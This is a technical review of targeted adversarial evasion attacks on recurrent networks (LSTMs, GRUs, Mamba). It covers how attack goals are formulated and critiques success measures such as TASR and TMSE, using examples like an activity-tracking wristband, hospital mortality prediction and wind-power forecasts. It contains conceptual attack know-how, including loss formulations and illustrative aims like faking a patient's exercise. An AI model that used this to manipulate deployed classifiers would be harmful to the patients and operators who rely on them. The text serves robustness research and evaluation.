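# Targeted adversarial attacks on recurrent networks for sequence classification and regression, and how their success is measured

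## Recurrent networks and what makes an attack on them targeted

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences, such as sensor readings, words or a hospital patient's hourly measurements. It reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so its output at any step depends on what came before. Like other neural networks, recurrent networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which small, deliberate changes to the input cause large changes in the output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer beforehand and succeeds only if the network under attack (the victim model) gives that answer or comes close to it.

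### The recursion and the gates

Write x_t for the input at step t, h_t for the hidden state and y_t for the output. Two functions then describe the whole network:

h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t),  y_t = f(h_t).

At each step, a recurrent network updates its hidden state h_t from the previous state and the new input x_t, then turns the state into an output y_t. In the simplest version, the update is h_t = tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b), where the matrix U weights the previous state, W weights the new input and b is a constant offset. The network uses the same trained U, W and b at every step, so it can read sequences of different lengths. Some papers shift the index. For example, Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, compute y_t from x_t and the state left over from the previous step. This makes no substantive difference, because x_t still affects y_t and the outputs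 after it.

The hidden state can be pictured as a moving point. In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020) used a network whose state had only two numbers to classify sine waves by their period. They plotted the states for 100 waves. Every path began at the same point, and the paths then separated into two regions of the plane, one for each class. To get the other answer, an attacker has to move a path from one region into the other.

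Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this with a second vector, the cell state, and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate how much new content enters, and the output gate how much of the cell state shows in h_t. (To fit an LSTM into the recursion above, let the hidden state stand for both vectors together.)

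The gated recurrent unit (GRU) manages with one vector and two gates. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, writes its update as

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t,

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and h̃_t is a candidate state that mixes the new input with the old state. Where an entry of the update gate z_t is 0.95, the unit keeps 95 per cent of the old value and takes 5 per cent of the new one. The other gate, the reset gate, sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Engineers often prefer the GRU because it needs fewer parameters for similar accuracy.

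State-space models are a newer family whose update has no tanh around it. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) gives the recursion for Mamba, a widely used state-space model, as h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t. The matrices A_t and B_t depend on the current input, so they act roughly like gates. Mamba can use earlier inputs only through what h_t retains of them. It is recurrent in that sense, but *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) cautions against extending results for its successor, Mamba-2, to conventional recurrent networks. Likewise, an attack that works on an LSTM may fail on Mamba.

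### What the network outputs, and who uses it

What an attacker can ask for depends on the form of the output. Four forms matter.

Some networks give **one label per sequence**. They read all L steps and classify once, usually from the last state. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked such a classifier, an LSTM that averages over all steps to label film reviews positive or negative. Networks with one output per sequence are still in everyday use for sensor-type data. *Neural Networks for Temporal Pattern Recognition and Dynamic Arm Gesture Speed Estimation* (2026) compares eighteen architectures, six of them recurrent, for reading arm gestures to control a robot, and each returns a single number per sequence.

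Other recurrent networks give **one label per step**. In one of Joe and colleagues' tasks, an LSTM reads 76 numbers from a patient's record every hour for 48 hours and each time predicts whether the patient will die. In another, the network predicts at every step which of 22 people is wearing an accelerometer.

When a network outputs **one value per step**, that value is a quantity and the network is a regressor. Joe and colleagues use one network to set a car's steering angle from camera images and another to estimate a building's electricity use from weather sensors. Their clinical and energy tasks date from 2022. In electrical engineering, *Accounting for Hysteresis and Eddy Currents in Finite Element Simulations* (2026) uses a GRU to predict the magnetic field in a laminated iron core at each time step of a simulation.

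A **multi-step forecast** is a series of future values, such as the next 24 hours of electricity demand, that the network produces after reading past data. Every input comes before every output, so a change anywhere in the past data can affect any part of the forecast. *AI-Driven Channel State Information (CSI) Extrapolation for 6G* (2026) covers a related use in wireless engineering, where LSTMs and GRUs predict how a radio channel will behave.

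Language models also output one label per step, which is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Transformers, which use attention to look back over the whole text, had largely replaced recurrent networks for language modeling. Recurrence returned because the memory that attention needs grows with the text, while a recurrent state stays the same size. The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) therefore process the sequence mostly with Mamba-2 layers, which are recurrent, and keep only a few attention layers. The largest of them, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and accepts a million tokens of context. NVIDIA measured up to about six times the throughput of comparable open models, though recurrence is not the only difference between them. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that production models commonly use one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. An attack on such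 a hybrid is only partly an attack on a recurrent network, because the attention layers can still reach back to inputs that the hidden state has lost.

### Perturbation, bound and what the attacker knows

A GRU can classify each stretch of readings from a wristband's accelerometer and gyroscope as one of six activities. Deka and colleagues studied a similar network in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), which lists health monitoring, patient rehabilitation and athletics among the uses of activity recognition. An attacker might want the GRU to output "walking" when the wearer is standing still, for example to credit a patient with exercise they didn't do.

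The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the readings, with one part δ_t for each step. The victim then runs exactly as before on the altered input:

h'_t = g(h'_{t-1}, x_t + δ_t),  y'_t = f(h'_t),

starting from the same h_0. Its parameters stay as training left them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack and keeps the word "poisoning" for attacks on training. (NIST's "targeted poisoning" is therefore something else: the attacker there tampers with training data so as to spoil the model's answers on a few chosen samples.)

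Without a limit on δ, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the standing signal with a recording of someone walking. The perturbation bound ε prevents this by limiting every entry of δ_t to at most ε in absolute value (‖δ_t‖_∞ ≤ ε for every t). Joe and colleagues scale their inputs to between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.05 lets each reading change by up to a twentieth of the full range. Two attacks with the same ε are comparable only if both teams scaled their data in the same way.

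The bound also sets no separate limit on the total change. In the hourly mortality task, the attacker may shift all 48 × 76 = 3,648 numbers at once, each by up to ε. Other measures limit the overall size of δ or the number of steps that the attacker changes. Limiting the number of steps suits text, where the attacker has to replace whole words and cannot shift them slightly. A small ε makes sense for images because a person looking at the altered picture should not notice the change. Hardly anyone inspects raw accelerometer readings by eye, so the choice of ε for sensor data is closer to a convention.

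Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the victim model's architecture and parameters, for instance from extracting the model file from the wristband's app, and can calculate how any change to the input would change the output. A grey-box attacker knows only the architecture, for example that the app uses a GRU of a certain size. A black-box attacker knows neither and can at most feed in readings and see which activity the app reports.

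NIST defines these categories slightly differently. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and an attacker who has the parameters but not the data counts as grey-box. Joe and colleagues call their attack white-box, but it assumes only the model and "some examples of input streams", so NIST would probably classify it as grey-box. Papers on attacks against recurrent networks focus mostly on access to the parameters, because the gradients are computed from them. White-box attacks test a model against the worst case, though they may look unrealistic. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical.

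### Targeted and untargeted

An untargeted attack on the wristband succeeds if the GRU outputs any of the five labels other than "standing". A targeted attack succeeds only if the GRU outputs "walking", so "sitting" counts as a failure even though it is also wrong. The two goals are easy to confuse. Under NIST's general definition of evasion, the attacker chooses the class, yet DeepFool, one of the attacks NIST lists as evasion, is untargeted.

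When a classifier has only two classes and gives each sequence one label, there is no difference between a targeted and an untargeted attack. Papernot and colleagues note that, in their film review classifier, lowering the probability of one class necessarily raises that of the other. A high "targeted" success rate on such a classifier is therefore no stronger evidence than the same untargeted rate.

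When a network outputs one label per step, targeted and untargeted attacks differ even with two classes. Hourly predictions of "will die" or "will survive" over 48 hours can form 2^48 possible sequences, about 281 trillion. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any sequence except the correct one, while a targeted attack must produce one particular sequence, which may well include hours where the prediction should stay correct.

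A regressor's output is nearly always slightly wrong, so an untargeted attack on one tries to make the error large. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a value y^a_t for each step (a for attacker) and tries to bring the output close to it. Semi-targeted attacks fall in between and aim for a range of values. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues formulated the targeted goal as finding the smallest perturbation that brings the whole output sequence within an acceptable error Δ of the attacker's sequence, which measures how much change an attack needs. Joe and colleagues instead fix the perturbation bound ε and measure how close the output can get to the attacker's values, which shows how much control a given amount of change provides.

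### How recurrent victims differ from image classifiers

An image classifier takes in a whole picture and gives one answer. In a recurrent network, δ_t enters h_t, h_t enters h_{t+1}, and so a change at one step can act on every output that follows. (Bidirectional networks, which also read the sequence backwards, are an exception: there a change can reach earlier outputs as well.)

How long the effect lasts depends on the network under attack. Suppose the hidden state is a single number with the update h_t = λh_{t-1} + x_t. A change of δ at one step shifts the state k steps later by λ^k δ. After ten steps, about 35 per cent of the shift remains if λ is 0.9, but only 0.1 per cent if λ is 0.5. If the attacker adds the same δ at every step, the shifts accumulate towards δ/(1 − λ), or 10δ when λ is 0.9. In real networks, the gates vary the equivalent of λ from step to step and from one entry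 of the state to another, but a small bound on each input can still allow a large movement of the state.

Because a recurrent network carries its state from one step to the next, a targeted attacker can use early changes to the input to prepare the state for a much later output. But if the target is "walking" now and "standing" a few steps later, pushing the state strongly towards "walking" may make "standing" harder to reach.

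Deka and colleagues see this as a real difference from attacks on images, where the attacker calculates the change to each pixel from the original picture and one pixel's change does not affect another's. The distinction holds for attacks that calculate the change once, but less well for those that recalculate it after every small adjustment. The difference shrinks further when the attacker has the complete sequence before changing any of it, as with a film review, because the recurrent network can then be laid out across its time steps as an ordinary deep network with repeated weights.

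In a live stream, by contrast, an attacker altering the thirtieth reading from the wristband can choose only δ_30, because the network has already processed the first twenty-nine readings and the thirty-first does not exist yet. The best choice depends on later readings, because the hidden state will carry the effect of δ_30 into the steps where they arrive. Joe and colleagues take these two constraints, a fixed past and an unseen future, from 2019 work by Gong and colleagues on speech recognition, where the victim network produces one output at the end of the recording. In the tasks Joe and colleagues study, the victim produces an output at every step, so the attacker has to choose each δ_t for both the current target and later ones.

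## Target labels for classifiers and how success is counted

To steer a classifier towards a chosen label, an attacker needs a number that falls as the output gets closer to that label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives the target label y^a the probability p(y^a), the loss is −log p(y^a), which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. For a network that labels each sequence once, the attacker's problem is to

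minimise −log p(y^a | x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ_t‖_∞ ≤ ε for every t.

A network with one label per step has one loss per step. By default Joe and colleagues add these losses up, which with cross-entropy gives

minimise Σ_t −log p_t(y^a_t | x_1 + δ_1, …, x_t + δ_t), subject to the same bound.

The summed loss is easy to differentiate, but it doesn't measure how many targets an attack hits. Suppose there are two time steps and two classes, so the label with a probability above 0.5 is the prediction. An attack that gives the two target labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a total loss of 1.02 and hits one target. An attack that gives them 0.55 and 0.51 has a higher loss, 1.27, but hits both. A low success rate can therefore result from the attacker's choice of loss as well as from the victim model's robustness.

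### Two classes, and more than two

An untargeted attacker maximises the loss on the true label without specifying a target label. With two classes, targeted and untargeted attackers still have the same goal, as in the film review classifier. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks on text models, states this as a general rule. Let A be the true label, B the other label, and s the network's score for B minus its score for A. Then p(B) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and p(A) = 1 − p(B), so both attackers have to raise s.

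The targeted and untargeted gradients also point in the same direction and differ only in length. The targeted attacker moves the input along p(A)·∇s and the untargeted attacker along p(B)·∇s, where ∇s is the gradient of s with respect to the input. Many attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so their targeted and untargeted steps are identical. If an attack uses the gradient's actual size, the targeted form does better at the start, because p(B) is close to zero when the network is confident of A, and this shrinks the untargeted step.

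This argument holds only when each sequence has a single label. With one label per step, each attacker follows a weighted sum of such terms. The targeted attacker gives most weight to steps where A is still likely, which are the ones left to flip, while the untargeted attacker gives most weight to steps where B is already likely. The two can therefore move in different directions even if the target is wrong at every step.

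In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce perturbations in one pass or a few. They attacked LSTMs and other two-class classifiers on three time-series datasets, training the attacking network to minimise the loss towards the inverted label. The better variant on each dataset changed the LSTM's prediction for 67 to 79 per cent of test inputs, with a large perturbation bound of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. Because there are only two classes, these are in effect untargeted success rates. They name classification with several classes as the more general case still to be tested.

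Even with two classes, an attack can be easier in one direction than the other, and a single success rate for both directions would hide the difference. In the sine-wave task of Deka and colleagues, a GRU separates waves with periods between 5 and 6 from all others. Attacks changed the GRU's classification more often, and with smaller perturbations, for waves inside this range than for waves outside it.

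When there are three or more classes, untargeted and targeted attacks have different goals. Suppose the wristband's GRU gives "standing" a probability of 0.60, "sitting" 0.35 and "walking" 0.05. An untargeted attacker only needs to lower "standing" until "sitting" overtakes it. An attacker who wants "walking" has to raise its probability above both of the others, and the small change to the input that favours "sitting" may not help. Roth and colleagues describe an untargeted attack as moving towards the nearest decision boundary and a targeted attack as moving towards a specific one.

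### Counting sequences and counting steps

The standard score for a targeted attack on a classifier is the share of attacked inputs that end up with the attacker's label. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on image models, define it that way and use the same denominator, all adversarial examples, for the untargeted rate. Carried over to sequences with one label each, this is the per-sequence targeted success rate:

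rate = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ'_i = y^a_i],

where N is the number of attacked sequences, ŷ'_i is the victim's label for the altered sequence i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

For networks with one label per step, Joe and colleagues use the targeted attack success ratio (TASR), which counts time steps within a sequence of length L:

TASR = (1/L) Σ_t 1[ŷ'_t = y^a_t].

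The per-sequence rate measures how often the attacker gets the one answer they chose for a sequence. TASR measures the share of time steps at which the output is the one they chose. A high TASR doesn't imply that the attacker ever gets a whole target sequence. With an average TASR of 0.9, the share of sequences that match the target at every step could range from 0, if each sequence misses a tenth of its steps, to 0.9, if nine sequences in ten match fully and the tenth never matches. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.9, only about 0.6 per cent of 48-step sequences would match throughout.

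The right score depends on the intended harm. An attack meant to make a hospital monitor show "will survive" for most of the night can succeed despite a few misses, but an attack that must prevent every alarm cannot.

TASR also assumes that each output step corresponds to the target step at the same position. That fits sensor streams but not translation, where the wanted words may appear one position later, making every comparison fail. Roth and colleagues list several goals that papers on translation models call targeted, from changing one particular output word to any other word, to making a set of chosen words appear anywhere. In their example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence makes a translation model output "22°C" in German. The natural way to score such an attack is to check whether the chosen phrase appears, and the result can't be compared with a TASR.

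### The score before any attack

An attacker might take a ten-step sequence whose true label is A throughout and target A for the first five steps and B for the last five. A model that classifies every step correctly already matches this target at half the steps before the attacker changes the input.

| Output | TASR | Share of the possible gain | Full target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model: A at all ten steps | 0.5 | 0 | no |
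| Three of the last five steps flipped to B | 0.8 | 0.6 | no |
| All ten steps flipped to B | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| Five A, then five B | 1.0 | 1 | yes |

The third column corrects for the starting score s, the TASR of the untouched model:

share of the possible gain = (TASR − s)/(1 − s).

For the attack that flips three steps, the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Flipping all ten steps would be a perfect untargeted attack, but it scores 0 here because it adds five hits and five misses. An attack that changes nothing also scores 0, so it would be clearer still to report two rates: the fraction changed among the steps that needed to change (three of five in the second row) and the fraction left unchanged among the rest (five of five).

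For two classes the starting score has a simple formula. Let q be the model's accuracy per step, assumed equal throughout, and w the share of steps at which the target differs from the truth. Then

s = (1 − w)q + w(1 − q).

If the target is wrong at every step, w is 1 and s is 1 − q, the model's ordinary error rate. *WeDef* (2022) derives the same result for text classifiers in the context of backdoor attacks, where the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training. On a clean two-class model, "attack success" is 1 minus accuracy. If the target is wrong at half the steps, s is 0.5 regardless of accuracy.

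The starting score is higher still when the attacker wants only a brief change. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes an attack on a three-class classifier that labels a sliding window over beam-loss signals from a particle accelerator. One perturbation, confined to windows 190 to 205, changed the label there from "channeling" to "partial well" and left the rest of the trace unchanged. The attack was untargeted, because it was designed only to lower confidence in the true class, and the evidence is a single trace judged by eye. If an attacker had targeted exactly this outcome on a trace of 400 windows, a model that classified every window correctly would have a TASR of 0.96 before the attack, and complete success would add only 0.04.

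Starting scores also distort comparisons between attacks. Joe and colleagues use a target that switches between two labels over time. They report that, at the largest ε tested, their Predictive attack reaches on average 98 per cent of the TASR of the Clairvoyant attack, a reference that sees all future inputs. It reaches 138 per cent of the TASR of the Greedy attack, which considers only the current step. Both figures are ratios of raw scores. The following scores are assumed, chosen to give nearly the same ratios with a starting score of 0.5.

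| Comparison | Assumed scores | Ratio of raw scores | Ratio of gains over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive to Clairvoyant | 0.88 and 0.90 | 98% | 0.38/0.40 = 95% |
| Predictive to Greedy | 0.88 and 0.64 | 138% | 0.38/0.14 = 271% |
| Greedy to Clairvoyant | 0.64 and 0.90 | 71% | 0.14/0.40 = 35% |

A shared starting score pulls every ratio towards 100 per cent. This makes the Predictive attack look closer to the ideal than it is and hides much of its lead over the Greedy attack. In this example, correcting for this lowers the headline figure by only three points and nearly doubles the lead over the Greedy attack, so it would strengthen Joe and colleagues' case for planning ahead.

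The size of the effect in their experiments is hard to determine, because their text and tables give each victim's ordinary performance but not its TASR before the attack. On the two tasks with two classes, though, their table of attacks with degraded predictions lists Greedy scores of 0.56 (handwritten digits, ε = 0.08) and 0.52 (hospital mortality, ε = 0.15). If the target pattern divides the steps about equally between the two labels, the score before the attack would already be about 0.5, and the Greedy attack achieved almost nothing. The other two classification tasks have 10 and 22 classes, so the true label is often neither of the attacker's two and the score before the attack is much nearer to 0. An average of raw ratios over all four tasks therefore mixes scores with different baselines.

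### Six activities, thirty attacks

The wristband-style GRU of Deka and colleagues shows how much targeted and untargeted success rates can differ on one recurrent network. They sampled 300 test signals that the network classified correctly and perturbed each reading by at most 0.15, computing the perturbation step by step from the hidden state. Each signal gets one label, so the score is the per-sequence rate.

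Deka and colleagues publish a table of percentages for each pair of true and target activity. The counts below are calculated from that table. The smallest row sizes that fit all the percentages are 62, 52, 36, 44, 44 and 62, which add up to 300.

| True activity (signals) | Walking | Upstairs | Downstairs | Sitting | Standing | Lying | Any wrong label (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
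| Walking (62) | – | 34 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 0 | 55 |
| Walking upstairs (52) | 24 | – | 16 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 44 |
| Walking downstairs (36) | 18 | 31 | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Sitting (44) | 5 | 5 | 3 | – | 43 | 0 | 44 |
| Standing (44) | 34 | 10 | 13 | 44 | – | 0 | 44 |
| Lying (62) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | – | 13 |

The untargeted attack succeeded on 231 of 300 signals (77 per cent). The targeted attacks, five for each signal, succeeded 370 times in 1,500 (about 25 per cent). As a measure of control over this network, the untargeted rate is three times too high.

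Success varied so much between pairs of classes that neither figure describes a typical pair. The attack got standing classified as sitting every time, and sitting as standing in 43 of 44 cases, which Deka and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two activities. The only signals it got classified as "lying" were 3 of the 52 from walking upstairs. Lying was also the hardest activity to disguise as something else. Excluding it raises the pooled targeted rate to 349 of 952, or 37 per cent, so the average depends a good deal on which classes the dataset contains.

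The success rate also depends on the direction of the change. Turning standing into walking, which would credit a motionless patient with exercise, worked on 34 of 44 signals (77 per cent), while turning walking into standing worked on only 13 of 62 (21 per cent).

### Which inputs, which target, which bound

Deka and colleagues attacked only signals that the network had classified correctly, so their success rate before the attack is zero for every target. Without that filter, some of the network's ordinary errors would count as successes. For example, it labels 18.5 per cent of sitting signals as standing without any attack.

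The choice of denominator can change the result for the same attack. Suppose a two-class model classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly, and an attack towards the inverted true label flips 60 of those 80, while the 20 inputs the model already got wrong stay wrong. Then 60 per cent of all predictions have changed, 80 per cent are now wrong, and the success rate among correctly classified inputs is 75 per cent. Baronov and colleagues report the share of changed predictions as the "fooling rate" and separately give the accuracy after the attack, which they call "target accuracy". Here "target" means the model under attack, and a low value is good for the attacker.

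Leaving out misclassified inputs complicates comparisons between models, because each model gets different inputs wrong. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 image classifiers on a common set of 1,000 images but excludes, for each model, the images it misclassifies, so the models' success rates may be calculated over different images. Keeping only the inputs that every model gets right would remove this difference but would also favour easy inputs.

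Even when the starting score is zero, some successes may not be due to the attacker's optimisation, because random noise within the same bound also flips some labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include such noise as a baseline in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. Their main victim is a transformer, but the same scoring applies to recurrent networks. They attack only correctly classified series, draw the target at random from the other classes, and report both the success rate and the F1 score for the target class (a measure that combines precision and recall). On electrocardiograms, a standard gradient attack reached the target in about 95 per cent of cases, and noise with random signs did so in about 9 per cent. On one synthetic dataset, the figures were about 50 and 3 per cent.

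The attacker's choice of target can matter more than any of this. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) distinguish three cases for image classifiers: a target drawn at random from the wrong labels (average case), the wrong label that is easiest to reach (best case), and the hardest one (worst case). They treat an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest result.

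The activity table gives rough figures for all three. A random target would succeed about 25 per cent of the time. Choosing the easiest target for each activity succeeds on 186 of 300 signals (62 per cent), and choosing the hardest succeeds on 2 (under 1 per cent). Carlini and Wagner choose the easiest and hardest label for each input separately, which would widen the gap between the two figures. The untargeted attack does better than the easiest target, at 77 per cent, because it can move signals of the same activity to different labels. For walking, the best single target succeeds on 34 signals and the untargeted attack on 55.

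The success rate in a single cell is imprecise. The row for walking downstairs has 36 signals, so each signal changes the rate by 2.8 percentage points. If the true success rate were 8 per cent, 36 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, so the zeros in that row don't establish that the attack is impossible.

A success rate at one perturbation bound is also a poor guide to the rate at another. In *RoBIC*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) plot untargeted success against perturbation size. They object that a score at one arbitrary point depends on the model's starting accuracy, so they measure how large a perturbation must be to halve that accuracy. An ordinary ResNet50 image classifier starts at 77.9 per cent accuracy, and a version trained on adversarial examples starts at 60.8 per cent. The second model therefore looks worse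 under tiny perturbations, but halving its accuracy takes about 25 times as much distortion in the white-box test.

For a targeted attack on a recurrent network, the nearest equivalent would be the ε at which TASR is halfway between its starting score and 1. Joe and colleagues plot TASR over a range of ε, so a reader who knows the starting score can estimate this value. The activity table covers only one bound, 0.15, so it doesn't show whether the attacker could reach "lying" at 0.2 or not at all.

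## Target values for regressors and how closeness to them is scored

A classifier either outputs the attacker's label or it doesn't, but a regressor's output is rarely exactly right even without an attack. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, point out that a classifier's label should stay the same under a small perturbation, whereas a regressor's output has to change when its input does. For example, if the measured wind speed rises slightly, the predicted wind power should rise slightly too. Because no boundary separates a regressor's right outputs from its wrong ones, researchers have to choose one or measure distances instead.

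*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) defines an attack on a regression network as a perturbation that moves the output by at least a threshold θ. This criterion is untargeted because the output can move in any direction.

### Stating the goal

In the formulas below, y_t is the victim's original output, y'_t is its output under attack, y^a_t is the attacker's target, and y*_t is the true value.

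Papernot and colleagues aim for an output within an acceptable error Δ of the target (‖y' − y^a‖ < Δ), but they don't specify the norm. If the norm is the largest difference at any step, every step has to be within Δ of its target, whereas an average lets many close steps make up for one distant one. They ran a small test on a simple recurrent network trained on 100 synthetic pairs of ten-step sequences. They set out to change one output value at step 5 and another at step 8, and did so mainly by changing one input value at step 4 and one at step 6. Their evidence is a plot of one example, and they left a quantitative evaluation for later.

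Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, ask for a shift of at least t. Their victims estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from brain signals, and they are linear models and small feed-forward networks, not recurrent ones. Meng and colleagues adapt Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers so that it minimises

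‖δ‖₂ + c · max{y + t − y', 0},

where c weights the second term against the size of the perturbation. The second term is zero once the output has risen by t, and from then on the optimiser only makes δ smaller. The attack counts as a success if y' ≥ y + t.

Meng and colleagues first define the goal as an output at least t above the true value, but they calculate both the loss and the success rate relative to the model's original output. If the model's original estimate is 0.15 too low, an attack with t = 0.2 can succeed by producing an estimate that is only 0.05 too high.

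The criterion also sets no upper limit on the shift. With t = 0.2, the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack raised one network's average drowsiness estimate by 0.200, with a success rate of 99.94 per cent. A simpler gradient attack raised it by 0.245, with a success rate of 99.54 per cent. The success rate therefore barely distinguishes an attack that produces the requested shift from one that overshoots it by more than a fifth.

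Meng and colleagues call this a target attack. Under the classification that Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) propose in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, it would be semi-targeted, because a whole range of outputs satisfies it. They give each of the three goals a formal objective:

- **Untargeted:** maximise the loss between y' and the true values y*.
- **Semi-targeted:** maximise the same loss, but keep the output within limits that the attacker sets, for example a_t ≤ y'_t ≤ b_t at every step.
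- **Targeted:** minimise the loss between y' and the target y^a.

An untargeted attacker cannot control how large the error becomes and may produce a forecast so unrealistic that the operator notices. A semi-targeted attacker can prevent this by keeping the forecast within a permitted range, but still wants the largest error that range allows. If the true value is 0.55 and the range is 0.5 to 0.75, the attacker wants the output to be 0.75. To compute such attacks, Heinrich and colleagues subtract a penalty for leaving the range from the loss and give it a weight of 1,000, so that a small violation outweighs almost any gain in error.

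Their targets for an eight-hour wind power forecast are a rising line, a falling line, a constant and a zigzag. The first three represent realistic scenarios, and the zigzag tests how arbitrary the attacker can make the forecast. They chose all four by hand and suggest generating realistic targets automatically in future work.

Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, instead derive the target from the victim's own output. Their victims are LSTMs that forecast the next value of a share price or a household's power use from a window of past readings. A directional attack has the target y + α|y|, with α = 1 for up and α = −1 for down. An amplitude attack has the target lim(τ, y), which caps the output at a threshold τ. A time-window attack applies either of these between two chosen times t₁ and t₂ and is meant to leave the rest alone. For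 three outputs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the formulas give these targets:

| Goal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Directional, up (α = 1) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Directional, down (α = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplitude, τ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time window, up at step 2 only | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

When the outputs are positive, the "up" target doubles every value and the "down" target is a flat line at zero. An attacker who only wants a higher forecast may be satisfied with much less than a doubling, so distance to these targets is a poor measure of success. For the amplitude goal, closeness to the target can overstate success. Wherever the output is already below the cap, the target is the original output, so an attack that changes nothing scores perfectly at those steps.

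In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a more general formula for targets, y^a_t = a·y_t + c_t, where y_t is the model's original forecast. They attack large pre-trained forecasting models, not conventional recurrent networks. When c_t = 0, a positive a rescales the forecast and a negative a flips it. When a = 1, setting c_t = b·t adds a steady drift, and making c_t nonzero at only a few steps changes only those steps. The attacker can also set how far the target is from the original forecast. Like Govindarajulu and colleagues, they start from the model's forecast rather than the true future values, because an attacker doesn't know those.

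### Targeted mean squared error

Once there is a target value for every step, the simplest score is the average squared distance to it. Joe and colleagues call this the targeted mean squared error:

TMSE = (1/L) Σ_t (y'_t − y^a_t)².

A TMSE of zero means that the victim produced the attacker's sequence exactly. Any other value is hard to interpret by itself.

One reason is that TMSE depends on the units. Expressing the same electricity forecast in watts and not kilowatts multiplies it by a million. Standardising the data (rescaling it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) removes the units but doesn't make datasets comparable. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, ran targeted attacks on PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a linear forecaster. Neither is recurrent, but the scoring would be the same if they were. They usefully report the distance to the target before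 the attack as well. These are their figures for PatchTST on three of six datasets, with the reduction calculated from them:

| Dataset | TMSE before the attack | TMSE after their strongest attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.386 | 0.271 | 30% |
| ETTm1 | 0.300 | 0.117 | 61% |
| Electricity | 0.150 | 0.071 | 53% |

The attacked model on ETTh1 is still further from its target than the untouched model on the electricity data, so judging an attack's success requires the distances in the "before" column as well as those after the attack.

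Joe and colleagues give the ordinary mean squared error of their two recurrent regressors, 0.05 for steering and 0.01 for electricity use, but this measures distance to the true values, not to the target. Their plots of TMSE start at perturbation bounds of 0.04 and 0.06, so they don't show the TMSE without an attack either. The same TMSE can mean very different things depending on that baseline. Their target values vary over time between 1 and −1. If a target spends half its time at each extreme, a model that always outputs zero has a TMSE of 1. If the target moves between the extremes in straight lines, the same model has a TMSE of only 1/3. A TMSE of 0.35 after an attack would therefore show considerable control over the output in the first case and none in the second.

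The obvious remedy is to report the share of the original distance that the attack removed. Zhang and colleagues do this with a score they call relative error deviation. For a targeted attack it is

(E_before − E_after) / E_before,

where E is any measure of the distance to the target. (They add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) It equals 0 if the attack achieves nothing and 1 if it reaches the target. They warn that dividing by a very small starting error can make an attack look more effective than it is, so they also plot the absolute error against the size of the perturbation. The result depends on the choice of E as well. Halving every distance gives a score of 0.5 if E is the average absolute distance but 0.75 if E is the mean squared distance.

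An average can also hide one large miss. Suppose an attacker wants a particular eight-hour forecast. One attack misses the target by 0.1 in every hour. Another hits it exactly in seven hours and misses by 0.28 in the eighth. Both have a TMSE of about 0.01, but if the aim was to conceal a surge in demand in the eighth hour, the second attack has failed.

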